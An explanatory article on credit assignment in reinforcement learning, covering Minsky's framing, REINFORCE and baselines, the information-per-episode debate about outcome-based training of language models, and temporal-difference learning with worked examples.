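# Credit assignment from a single final outcome over long sequences of actions

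## What is credit assignment, and why does one final result leave it unsolved?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's actions caused a result. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward next time. When a reward immediately follows each action, there is little to work out. But if the program makes several hundred decisions and then learns only whether it won or lost, it can't tell from that result alone which decisions were responsible.

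The standard statement of the credit assignment problem comes from Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky observed that chess, checkers and writing computer programs all have a definite test of success, but that each success or failure follows a vast number of internal decisions. The problem is how a learning machine should divide the credit among those decisions.

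Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had doubted that it could. In a passage that Minsky quotes with approval, Newell wrote that "win, lose or draw", as the result of a whole game, probably held too little information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". Three possible results carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, however long the game. Newell's remedy was to get more information from each game by breaking the problem into goals and subgoals. When the machine achieves a goal, it reinforces the subgoals that led there; when it fails, it inhibits them. Each reply from the opponent also provides information, because it tests what the machine expected the opponent to do.

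Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that if winning a chess game takes a million decisions, each gets a millionth of the credit. He allowed that this works in special cases where the parts receiving credit are nearly independent, but the machines it worked for were weak problem-solvers. When decisions build on other decisions, and each adjustment must be small enough for learning to converge, he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He wanted a richer, more local definition of success, and a graded course of training in which each problem can be solved by simple combinations of methods learned on easier ones.

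Minsky pointed to the failure of a program by a researcher named Friedberg, which tried to learn to write very simple programs for a simulated computer, such as one that computes the logical AND of two bits. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and recorded success or failure. After a success, it made each of those instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. The program solved some extremely simple problems, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and reinforcing instructions one by one misplaces it. A follow-up paper reported performance only a little worse than chance and called this encouraging. Minsky was unimpressed, because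 the changes seemed mainly to make the search more random, which would naturally bring its performance closer to chance.

Friedberg's result is evidence that one crude way of spreading credit can be worse than no learning at all. This is a much weaker conclusion than Newell's claim that whole-game results contain too little information to learn from. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the same period was already learning something at every move.

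### States, actions and values

Later vocabulary makes the difficulty easier to see. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step t the learner is in some state s (a chess position, say) and picks an action a (a legal move). Strictly, the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state. One complete run from start to end, such as a game, is an episode. The horizon is the number of decisions in an episode, though researchers also use the word for the number of decisions between an action and the reward it affects. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

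G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

where T is the last step. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Every term in the sum except the last is then zero, so G_t equals R_T whatever t is. The opening move, the blunder on move 20 and the final checkmate all have exactly the same return.

(Many methods multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, for each step the learner has to wait for it. The returns then do differ from move to move, but only according to how near each move was to the end of the game, which is no guide to how good it was.)

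What separates a good move from a bad one is the return it would bring on average. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the learner follows its policy from there on. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and only then goes back to following its policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average choice in that state. The record of a single game contains none of these quantities, so the learner has to estimate them.

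### A three-move game

In one example game, the learner makes three moves, each either strong or weak, and then wins (1) or loses (0). Its chance of winning depends on how many of the moves were strong: 100% for three, 80% for two, 20% for one, and 0% for none. The learner knows nothing yet and chooses each move by coin flip, so it starts with a 50% chance of winning. A strong first move raises that to 70%, and a weak one lowers it to 30%.

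Here are two games it might play. The percentages are its chances of winning before and after each move.

| | A lost game | A won game |
|---|---|---|
| Opening move | strong: 50% → 70%, advantage +0.2 | strong: 50% → 70%, advantage +0.2 |
| Middle move | weak: 70% → 50%, advantage −0.2 | weak: 70% → 50%, advantage −0.2 |
| Last move | weak: 50% → 20%, advantage −0.3 | strong: 50% → 80%, advantage +0.3 |
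| Luck | 20% → 0%, change −0.2 | 80% → 100%, change +0.2 |

The opening move is good in the lost game, and the middle move is bad in the won game. A learner that credited every move with the final result would become less likely to play the good opening after the loss and more likely to play the bad middle move after the win. Luck makes this worse, because the three moves in the right-hand column lose one game in five, and the learner would then credit them with a loss even though their advantages are the same.

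The advantages also depend on the learner's policy. When the learner chose its moves by flipping coins, a strong opening won 40 percentage points more often than a weak one. Suppose the learner improves until it always plays strong moves after the opening. A strong opening now wins every time and a weak one wins 80% of the time, so the gap is 20 points. The rules of the game haven't changed, but an early mistake lowers the chance of winning by less when good play follows it.

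Sutton and Barto advise against giving the learner small rewards for good moves along the way, such as capturing a piece. A chess program rewarded for captures may find ways to take pieces but lose the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, and hints about how to achieve it belong in the program's initial policy or value function. This objection applies only partly to Newell's subgoals, because they receive credit only when the goal above them succeeds. Somebody still has to find the right subgoals, though, and a badly chosen one can receive credit just because it occurred in games that the program won for other reasons.

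### Credit as influence

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers share an informal idea of credit but disagree on how to define it mathematically. The survey proposes defining credit as a measure of an action's influence on an outcome, and credit assignment as the problem of learning that influence from a finite amount of experience.

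They illustrate it with a small problem in which only the first action affects the reward. The agent (the usual word for a learner that acts) starts at a fork, where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The agent goes on making choices afterwards, but they don't change the reward. Any policy that takes the right action at the fork is therefore optimal, even if it behaves randomly from then on. Every later action on the winning side is part of some optimal policy, but none of them is responsible for the win.

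Action values don't capture this distinction, because every action on the winning side has Q = 1, just like the decisive action at the fork. The advantage does better while the agent is still learning. If the agent flips a coin at the fork, V is 0.5 there, so the right action has an advantage of +0.5, while every later action has an advantage of 0. Once the agent takes the right action every time, V at the fork rises to 1 and the decisive action's advantage also drops to 0, even though that action alone still wins the episode. This doesn't matter for improving the policy, since there is nothing left to improve, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know why the agent won.

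Pignatelli and colleagues compare ten measures of influence and leave open which is best. They see a trade-off in which the measures that better guide changes to the learner's policy are harder to estimate. Knowledge of real causes would still apply if the goal or surroundings changed, but it is known to be hard to infer from a record of which events followed which. Action values capture only a statistical association between actions and outcomes, but they are easier to learn and are enough for picking the best action. A program can therefore play perfectly without having solved credit assignment in the full sense, and a decent estimate of the advantage is usually enough for learning to win.

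### Never having won at all

A learner can also fail because it explores too little, meaning it doesn't try enough different sequences of actions to come across a success. This problem has little to do with credit assignment. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a row with two options each, and only one sequence of choices earns the reward. An agent choosing at random will find that sequence about once in a million episodes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). After a thousand episodes, it has almost certainly received only zeros, and no credit assignment method can identify the better choices from a thousand identical results.

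Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration from credit assignment with a task in which the agent has to pick up a key, use it to open a door, and collect the reward behind the door. Exploration has to produce the first success, probably by luck, and then more of them. Credit assignment has to identify from those episodes that the key mattered. If either fails, the agent never learns to open the door, so distinguishing the two failures requires looking at the agent's experience. If that experience already includes a reasonable number of successes and the agent still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment.

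According to the survey, several widely used algorithms do fail in this way. They learn little from a few isolated successes, and do much better when the programmer makes them go over those successes more often. The survey calls the lowest success rate from which a method can start to learn a fundamental open question. It suggests comparing methods by this rate, since a method that needs fewer lucky episodes can handle harder problems.

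Feedback can be poor in several ways that are easy to confuse. It is sparse when the reward is zero at almost every step. It is delayed when many steps separate an action from the reward it affects. It is noisy when the same behaviour can lead to different results, as in the three-move game. It is partial when the final result measures only some of what the designer wanted.

Rewards are sparse throughout a chess game, but the delay between an action and its reward varies. Checkmate is rewarded immediately, while a mistake in the opening may not affect the result until 60 moves later. The cause of the delay also matters. If an agent picks up a key, the key is useful only if the agent goes on to find the door, so the actions in between deserve some of the credit. In other tasks, the result is settled early but arrives late, and the actions in between are irrelevant. Pignatelli and colleagues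 point out that most methods give more credit to actions closer to the reward. In tasks where the result is settled early, these methods credit the wrong actions.

All of this also applies to language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. An agent trying to repair a bug reads files, edits code and runs commands. Each message or tool call, together with the environment's reply, is one turn. The whole attempt is an episode, its horizon is the number of turns, and the final outcome might be whether the software passes its tests. The framework covers this case because Sutton and Barto let a step be any stage of decision-making and an action be any decision worth learning to make. Developers who train such an agent only on whether it passes or fails face the same question that Minsky asked in 1961, and writing a computer program was one of the cases he named.

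## How much can be learned by crediting every move with the final result?

The simplest way to divide the credit is uniform credit, which gives every move the same share. After a win, the learner makes each move it played a little more likely in that situation, and after a loss a little less likely. As in the three-move game, this can reward a bad move that happened to be part of a win. Those mistakes cancel out over many games, so uniform credit works, but it needs a lot of games, and the number rises steeply as games get longer.

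### Why the errors cancel

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a family of algorithms called REINFORCE improves a policy on average even when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. The derivation is short. Let θ stand for the learner's adjustable numbers (the weights, if it is a neural network), and π_θ(a|s) for the probability that its policy picks action a in state s. An episode τ has probability P_θ(τ) and final outcome R(τ), so the expected outcome is

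J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

The learner needs the gradient ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Only P_θ depends on θ, and the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P = P ∇log P. Therefore

∇J = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R ∇log P_θ(τ)]

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so the learner can estimate it by playing games. It might seem that the learner would also have to know how its opponent chooses moves, since P_θ(τ) includes the opponent's replies. It doesn't. P_θ(τ) is a product of the learner's probabilities and the environment's, the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't contain θ, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

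∇J = E[R · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]

Each term in the sum is the change to θ that would make one of the played moves more likely. The same R multiplies every term, so every move gets the same credit.

In the three-move game, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Over 100 games played by coin flip, the learner plays the strong opening in about 50 and wins 35 of them. It plays the weak opening in the other 50 and wins 15. Crediting every move with the result therefore pushes the learner towards the strong opening 35 times and towards the weak one 15 times. The strong opening ends up ahead by 20, even though no single game showed which opening was better. If a move had no effect on the result, it and its alternative would appear in equally many wins, and the pushes would cancel.

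The theorem concerns the average update. Williams did not prove that the learner reaches the best policy, and he noted that some versions have a small chance of settling permanently on a worse action. In his simulations, the whole-episode version was "especially slow", which did not surprise him because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

The common methods for training language models on a final result still give the same credit to every token (a word or piece of a word). Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter episodes. In Zhang's example of a longer episode, an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

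### Subtracting a baseline

In the count above, the losses taught the learner nothing, and 15 of the 50 wins pushed it the wrong way. A baseline reduces this noise. The learner subtracts some number b, usually the average outcome, and multiplies the sum by R − b instead of R:

∇J = E[(R − b) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]

This doesn't change the average. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 whatever θ is, so when θ changes, the changes in those probabilities add up to 0:

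E[∇log π] = Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying something that averages zero by b leaves the average at zero, as long as b does not depend on the actions it helps evaluate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) spells out this condition for language models.

Subtracting a baseline from the result reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average. Suppose a learner is adjusting its probability of playing the strong opening rather than the weak one, starting at one half. Without a baseline, each game contributes +2 (a win with the strong opening), −2 (a win with the weak one) or 0 (a loss). The average is 0.4, which is the true slope, and the variance is 1.84. With a baseline of 0.5, every game contributes +1 or −1. The average is still 0.4, but the variance drops to 0.84, so the learner gets the same precision from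 fewer than half as many games.

The reduction in variance can be much larger. Suppose the rules award 101 points for a win and 100 for a loss. The choice of moves is the same, but the variance without a baseline is now about 40,000. A baseline of 100.5 brings it back to 0.84. Williams described the problem in the simplest case, where a learner makes one choice between two actions and rewards are always positive. Without a baseline, the learner strengthens whichever action it takes and may end up favoring the worse one. If the baseline is anywhere between the two rewards, every update makes the better action more likely.

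For language models, a common source of the baseline is repetition. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt competes with the average of the others. Many programs use the average of the whole group, including the attempt in question, which breaks the independence condition. Han and Hu show that this does little harm: with G attempts it only shrinks the update by a factor of (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for eight attempts, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. (If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.)

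This kind of baseline can't remove the noise from the other moves. If the learner wins half its games, R − b is +0.5 or −0.5 every time, and the learner has to detect the effect of any one move from a result that also depends on all the other moves and on luck.

### How many games it takes

Suppose the learner wants to know whether one particular move helps. It can compare its win rate in games where it played the move with its win rate in games where it didn't. Near 50%, a single result has a variance of 1/4, so with n games on each side the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of √(1/(2n)). If the move shifts the chance of winning by δ, and the learner wants that shift to stand two standard errors clear of zero, then

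δ = 2√(1/(2n)), which gives n = 2/δ²

The opening in the three-move game has δ = 0.4, so about 13 games on each side are enough. A move worth one percentage point (δ = 0.01) requires 20,000 games on each side.

Suppose all-strong play is worth 0.5 more than all-weak play, regardless of the game's length, and this difference is spread evenly over T moves. Each move is then worth δ = 0.5/T, so n = 8T².

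| Moves per game | Effect of each move | Games needed on each side | Total moves played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 800 | 16,000 |
| 50 | 1 point | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 8 million | 16 billion |

Doubling the length of a game quadruples the number of games needed, and since each game is also twice as long, the total amount of play goes up eightfold.

The learner doesn't have to repeat this for each move, because REINFORCE in effect makes the comparisons for all fifty moves at once. If the learner chooses every move by coin flip, a batch of 40,000 fifty-move games contains about 20,000 with a strong first move and 20,000 without, and the same games split just as evenly on every later move.

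In some ways, the model underestimates how much can be learned. A learner can improve before it is sure about each move. With only a hundredth of the games in the table, it would still judge about 58% of the moves correctly, and switching to the moves that looked better would gain it about 4 of the 25 percentage points available. It could then collect fresh games with the improved policy. The assumption that every move matters equally is also close to a worst case. If five moves out of a thousand were worth 10 points each and the rest nothing, 200 games on each side would be enough to detect each of the five. A neural network also doesn't learn each move separately. A habit that affects a hundred of the thousand moves is worth 5 points in total, and its value shows up after 800 games.

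Real training runs suggest that these things matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that learned to reason from final results, trained on 5.3 million episodes, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines. Counting each token as a move, a 5,000-token answer would require 200 million episodes on each side. Most tokens are probably not real decisions, and the model could already do much of the work before this training began.

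In other ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes that the same choice comes up in every game, but few chess positions from the middle of a game recur. It also assumes that the learner plays the move half the time. If the learner plays a one-point move in only 1% of its games, it needs about a million games instead of 40,000. Some moves, like Friedberg's instructions, help only in combination with others, and their average effect may be close to zero until the learner finds the others.

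Old games also become outdated, because the learner played them with a policy it no longer has. It can correct for this by weighting each game by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to play it than the old one was. But Han and Hu point out that this weight is a product with one factor for every action, and over a long agent episode the products can differ by several orders of magnitude. A 1% difference at each of 1,000 steps, all in the same direction, compounds to a factor of about 21,000. A handful of episodes then dominates the average.

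### At most one bit per episode

There is also a limit that no method of dividing credit can get around, as long as it learns from the result alone. If an episode succeeds with probability p, its pass or fail carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, which is one reason why it helps that programs trained by self-play win about half their games. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.08 bits. A success would then be very informative, but 99 episodes in 100 are failures that the learner could have predicted.

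The limit on information per episode understates how much harder it is to learn when success is rare. Lowering the success rate from 50% to 1% cuts the limit by a factor of 12. But if an action makes success a tenth more likely, detecting the rise from 50% to 55% with the same two-standard-error test takes 800 episodes with the action and 800 without it. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 79,000 of each, 99 times as many.

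Even when the chance of winning is 50%, luck accounts for most of the one bit in each result. In the fifty-move game, random play nearly always leaves the chance of winning within a few percentage points of one half, so each result provides only about 0.004 bits of information about which moves were strong. Working out the better option for all fifty moves takes 50 bits, so any method that sees only coin-flip play and final results needs at least 14,000 games. REINFORCE's 40,000 games are about three times that minimum. Newell's doubt about how much "win, lose or draw" could teach was therefore partly justified, although a fast computer can play enough games to overcome the shortage of information in a game of fifty moves.

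### Is outcome-based training wasteful?

In 2025 this arithmetic became part of an argument about language models. In pretraining, developers train these models to predict the next token of existing text, and every token provides some feedback. Many then train them further by reinforcement learning, with one result for each long attempt.

Thinking Machines used the contrast to predict that training on final outcomes, which provides little information, shouldn't need to adjust billions of weights. In one experiment, it trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits of information. The company used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on instead. The smallest standard add-on for this model, with about 3 million parameters, learned as well as a model with all its weights free to change. This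 fits the idea that outcome-based training puts little information into a model, but it doesn't show that the training is a bad use of computing power, since the models did improve.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that this shortage of information is serious. He estimated that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 later on. A reasoning model that produces more than 10,000 tokens per attempt gets less than 1 bit for the whole attempt, and an agent on a long task might produce a million tokens for the same amount. By his estimate, reinforcement learning provides a thousand to a million times less information per unit of computation than pretraining.

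Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than either one. Graded scores for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. To explain why reinforcement learning had nevertheless done so well, Ord suggested that the limited information makes the models' improvement narrower. They become very good at what developers train them on and improve less at everything else.

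His follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when a model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the number of bits is the cause.

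The main reply to the argument from bits is that some bits are more useful than others. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining never does. It argues that this is because a success or failure bears directly on the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it, even though the text also contains relevant information.

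This is persuasive up to a point, though the post overstates it in calling the single bit "all signal". The bit is entirely about the right subject, but as the fifty-move game shows, it contains very little information about any particular action. The post also argues that feedback on every token is worth less, because training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. That comparison is doubtful because imitating fresh successes, once each, is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is which attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning may well work better because it has a baseline and learns from failures.

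A better test compares reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions from elsewhere, when the model has almost no room to store what it learns. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes in all. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Their explanation, which resembles the blog post's, is that over repeated attempts, features that affect success consistently occur with the reward while irrelevant ones average out, but a worked solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so the model has to use its tiny capacity on all of them.

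The size of the improvement is less certain, because a table elsewhere in the paper lists the same model at 88% on the same test before this training. On a set of six mathematics tests, including much harder ones, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40% to 50%, while training every weight raised it to 55%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also note that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems, and that another family needed about ten times as many parameters to do equally well.

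If that is right, a few bits can improve a model a lot when it is already close to succeeding, and the shortage matters when it isn't. The blog post acknowledges that nobody could teach a model language from scratch with one bit per attempt. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the target tasks, which raises the success rate enough to make the results informative and leaves less for reinforcement learning to change. Programs that learn a game from nothing have to get every bit from play.

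## How does a value function turn one result into a judgment on each move?

A game produces a sequence of positions as well as a result, and a learner with a good value function can see whether its chances rise or fall after each move, regardless of who wins. But the learner has to work out the values from the same games, and the main way to do this is to train the prediction for each position partly on the predictions for later positions.

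### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that learned this way. It scored a position using a weighted sum of board features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. Before moving, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. This gave the current position a second score that accounted for the likely next moves.

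The program also saved a score for each position it reached in play. On its next turn it subtracted the saved score from the new look-ahead score, and Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier position was probably better than its score, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in that position's favor. If delta was negative, the program shifted weight the other way. Samuel reasoned that if the two scores always matched, scoring a position would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

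After 28 practice games the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", but its learning was erratic, partly because it gave credit to the wrong positions. It ignored any score difference below a minimum size, so the credit for a spectacular move went to the position just before it instead of the earlier positions that had laid the groundwork. To correct this, Samuel had the program keep the old score until the difference grew large enough to count. This moved the credit back to earlier positions, though sometimes too far.

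A more basic weakness is that the rule only makes scores agree with later scores. A program that gave every position the same score would have a delta of zero on every move and would never learn. Samuel saw this problem and gave the example of a program that counts the squares on the board. He prevented it by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in its scores, so that they were always related to winning.

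### Learning from the next prediction

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) turned Samuel's comparison into a general method in which the last prediction is compared with the real result. One of its examples is a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

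For a game, let P_t be the prediction at position t, let m be the last position before the end, and let z be the final outcome. The conventional method moves every prediction a little towards the outcome:

change in P_t = α(z − P_t)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1. Over many games the prediction settles around the average outcome of the games that passed through that position, which is a Monte Carlo estimate. Sutton's simplest method, TD(0), puts the next prediction where the outcome was:

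change in P_t = α(P_{t+1} − P_t)

After the last position there is no next prediction, so the learner uses z instead, which Samuel's rule did not do. The quantity in brackets is the TD error. If the game gives a reward between the two positions, the learner adds it to this error. Training an earlier prediction towards a later one is called bootstrapping.

A learned estimate can be a better target than the actual result. Sutton illustrated this with a game in which the learner reaches a position it knows to be bad. Say it has lost 90 of the 100 games in which it reached that position. This time it arrives from a position it has never seen before, then wins by luck. The only game through the new position was a win, so the Monte Carlo estimate of its chance of winning is 100%. TD(0) instead moves the new position's value towards that of the bad position, about 10%. If the new position normally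 leads to the bad one, about 10% is right, regardless of this win. If the learner had lost, as it usually would, the Monte Carlo estimate would have been 0%, which is also wrong.

TD learning can need far fewer games than Monte Carlo. The value of the bad position already summarizes 100 games, none of which went through the novel position. If every game from the novel position goes through the bad one, the learner can use that value after a single visit to the novel position, while a Monte Carlo estimate would need about 100 games from there to be as accurate. TD learning therefore gets more from a game than the one bit in its result, because the sequence of positions shows which earlier games are relevant.

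Sutton also described a case in which this goes wrong. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the novel position came before it. The novel position is then a certain win, but TD(0) rates it by the record of all the games that went through the bad position. By definition, a state includes everything about the past that matters, so this mistake can happen only when the learner sees just part of the situation and two quite different situations may look like the same bad position. Monte Carlo estimates avoid the mistake because they use only what followed the novel position.

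### TD(λ) and eligibility traces

TD(0) also has a practical drawback, which is that news of a win travels back only one position per game. Sutton's main method, TD(λ), sends each TD error further back, but in shrinking amounts. The position just before the error gets the full correction, the one before it gets λ times as much, the one before that λ², and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If w stands for the learner's adjustable weights, the change at step t is

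Δw_t = α(P_{t+1} − P_t) · Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇P_k

Each ∇P_k is the direction in which changing the weights raises the prediction at position k. In the simplest case, each position has its own entry in a table, and ∇P_k picks out the entry for position k.

The learner doesn't need to store the whole game to compute this sum. It can keep a running total called an eligibility trace, which starts at zero and follows the rule

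e_t = ∇P_t + λe_{t−1}

At each step, the trace records how strongly each weight affected recent predictions, and each weight changes by the product of α, the TD error and its entry in the trace.

Sutton's test problem was a random walk along a row of seven states, A to G. Each walk starts at D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. Ending at G counts as a win (1) and ending at A as a loss (0). The true chances of winning from B, C, D, E and F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

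Suppose all the predictions start at 0.5 and the first walk goes D, E, F, win. The prediction doesn't change between D and E or between E and F, so those TD errors are zero. The final step has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = 0.1, F's prediction rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, E's by 0.05λ, and D's by 0.05λ².

| State | Before | After TD(0) | After TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | After TD(1) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
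| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.667 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.833 |

If the same walk happens again, TD(0) raises E to 0.505, because F is now worth more than E. D doesn't change until the third walk, when it rises to 0.5005. This slow backward spread becomes a serious problem when rewards come thousands of steps late. TD(1) raises all three states equally, as the conventional method would. That improves E's value, which was too low, but makes D's value too high when it was already correct.

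### The random-walk experiment

To find out which λ works best, Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and tried seven values from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, the learner went through the same 10 walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. TD(0) came closest to the true chances of winning, and TD(1), the conventional method, was furthest away. A published *Erratum* later corrected the graph of these results. The corrected average errors all lie between 0.19 and 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01, so TD(0)'s error was at most about a quarter lower than TD(1)'s.

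The result surprised people who knew that the conventional method gives the smallest possible error on the training walks. But fitting 10 walks well doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the next one. Sutton proved that TD(0), when trained repeatedly on the same set of walks, ends up with the values that would be correct if the steps in those walks had occurred at their true frequencies. It uses every step to learn how the walk moves, while the conventional method uses only where each walk ended.

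In the second experiment the learner saw each training set only once. TD(1) was again the worst, at every learning rate Sutton tried, but the best λ was now about 0.3. A single pass is too short for TD(0) to carry the results back to the middle of the row. Sutton pointed out that a learner that stored each walk could avoid this by working backwards through it, updating F first, then E towards F's new value, then D.

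Sutton's main theorem covers any process in which the next state depends only on the current one and every episode eventually ends, such as the random walk. If the learning rate is small enough, the predictions of TD(0) converge on average to the true expected outcomes, whatever values they start from. The proof requires the predictions to be linear in the weights and the state descriptions to be linearly independent, so there must be at least one weight for every state, much like a table. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, reported that Dayan had just extended the proof to every λ, but that no theory covered neural networks with several layers. The theorem also didn't apply to a learner whose policy changes as its predictions improve, which is the case that matters for learning to play.

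### How the result is divided among the moves

The TD errors in a game have a simple relationship to its result. Each is the difference between one prediction and the next, so when the learner adds them up, every prediction except the first cancels:

(P_2 − P_1) + (P_3 − P_2) + … + (z − P_m) = z − P_1

Without discounting, the judgments on the individual moves add up exactly to the difference between the final result and what the learner expected at the start.

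In the lost version of the three-move game, the learner's chances of winning before each move were 50%, 70% and 50%. The TD errors are +0.2, −0.2 and −0.5, which add up to −0.5. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 would give every move −0.5, including the good opening move.

The −0.5 for the last move combines its advantage of −0.3 with −0.2 of bad luck, because nothing separates the two between the learner's last decision and the result. Over many games the luck averages out. After the same three moves, the learner loses 80% of the time (a TD error of −0.5) and wins 20% of the time (+0.5), which makes an average of −0.3. In general, if the value function is correct, the average TD error after taking action a in state s is

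E[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) stands for the outcome itself if the game is over. So the TD error is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the advantage.

The TD error can be much less noisy than the final result. For the opening move, the baseline still left a variance of 0.84, but with correct values the TD error cuts it to zero. A strong opening always scores +0.2 and a weak one −0.2, so every game pushes the learner towards the strong opening by the same amount, whether the learner wins or loses.

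But the errors add up to the right total even when the value function is useless. If it rates every position at 50%, the last move gets all the credit, as happened in the first walk above. Credit goes to the right moves only if the predictions are accurate.

The cancellation also avoids a problem that Sutton and Barto warned about: a chess program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. If the reward is instead the change in the position's value, losing an earlier gain subtracts exactly as much as the gain added, so the program can't get a net reward from winning pieces and then losing the game.

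### When the value function is wrong

In many systems a separate policy chooses the actions, and the value function is used as a critic to evaluate them during training. The learner uses the critic's estimate of the advantage in place of R − b in the REINFORCE update. If the critic is wrong, some actions get the wrong credit, and playing more games won't fix this unless the critic improves.

Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed and tested, lets the designer decide how far to trust the critic. Write δ_t for the TD error after action t. Without discounting, the estimate is

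Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

If λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, and the estimate depends entirely on the critic. If λ = 1, the sum reduces to z − V(s_t), the final result minus a baseline. The critic's errors then cause no bias, but the estimate includes the noise from every later move. For values between 0 and 1, the formula is a weighted average of estimates that use the actual game for one, two, three or more steps and the critic for the rest.

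Suppose the critic in the three-move game rates the position after a strong opening at 20%, when the true figure is 70%, and has every other value right. With λ = 0, a strong opening gets −0.3 in every game and a weak one gets −0.2, so the learner shifts towards the weak opening for as long as the critic's error lasts. After a strong opening, the next TD error averages +0.5, because the critic rates the later positions correctly. With λ = 0.9, the strong opening therefore averages −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.15, while the weak one still averages −0.2. The learner now shifts towards the strong opening, but its updates are noisier.

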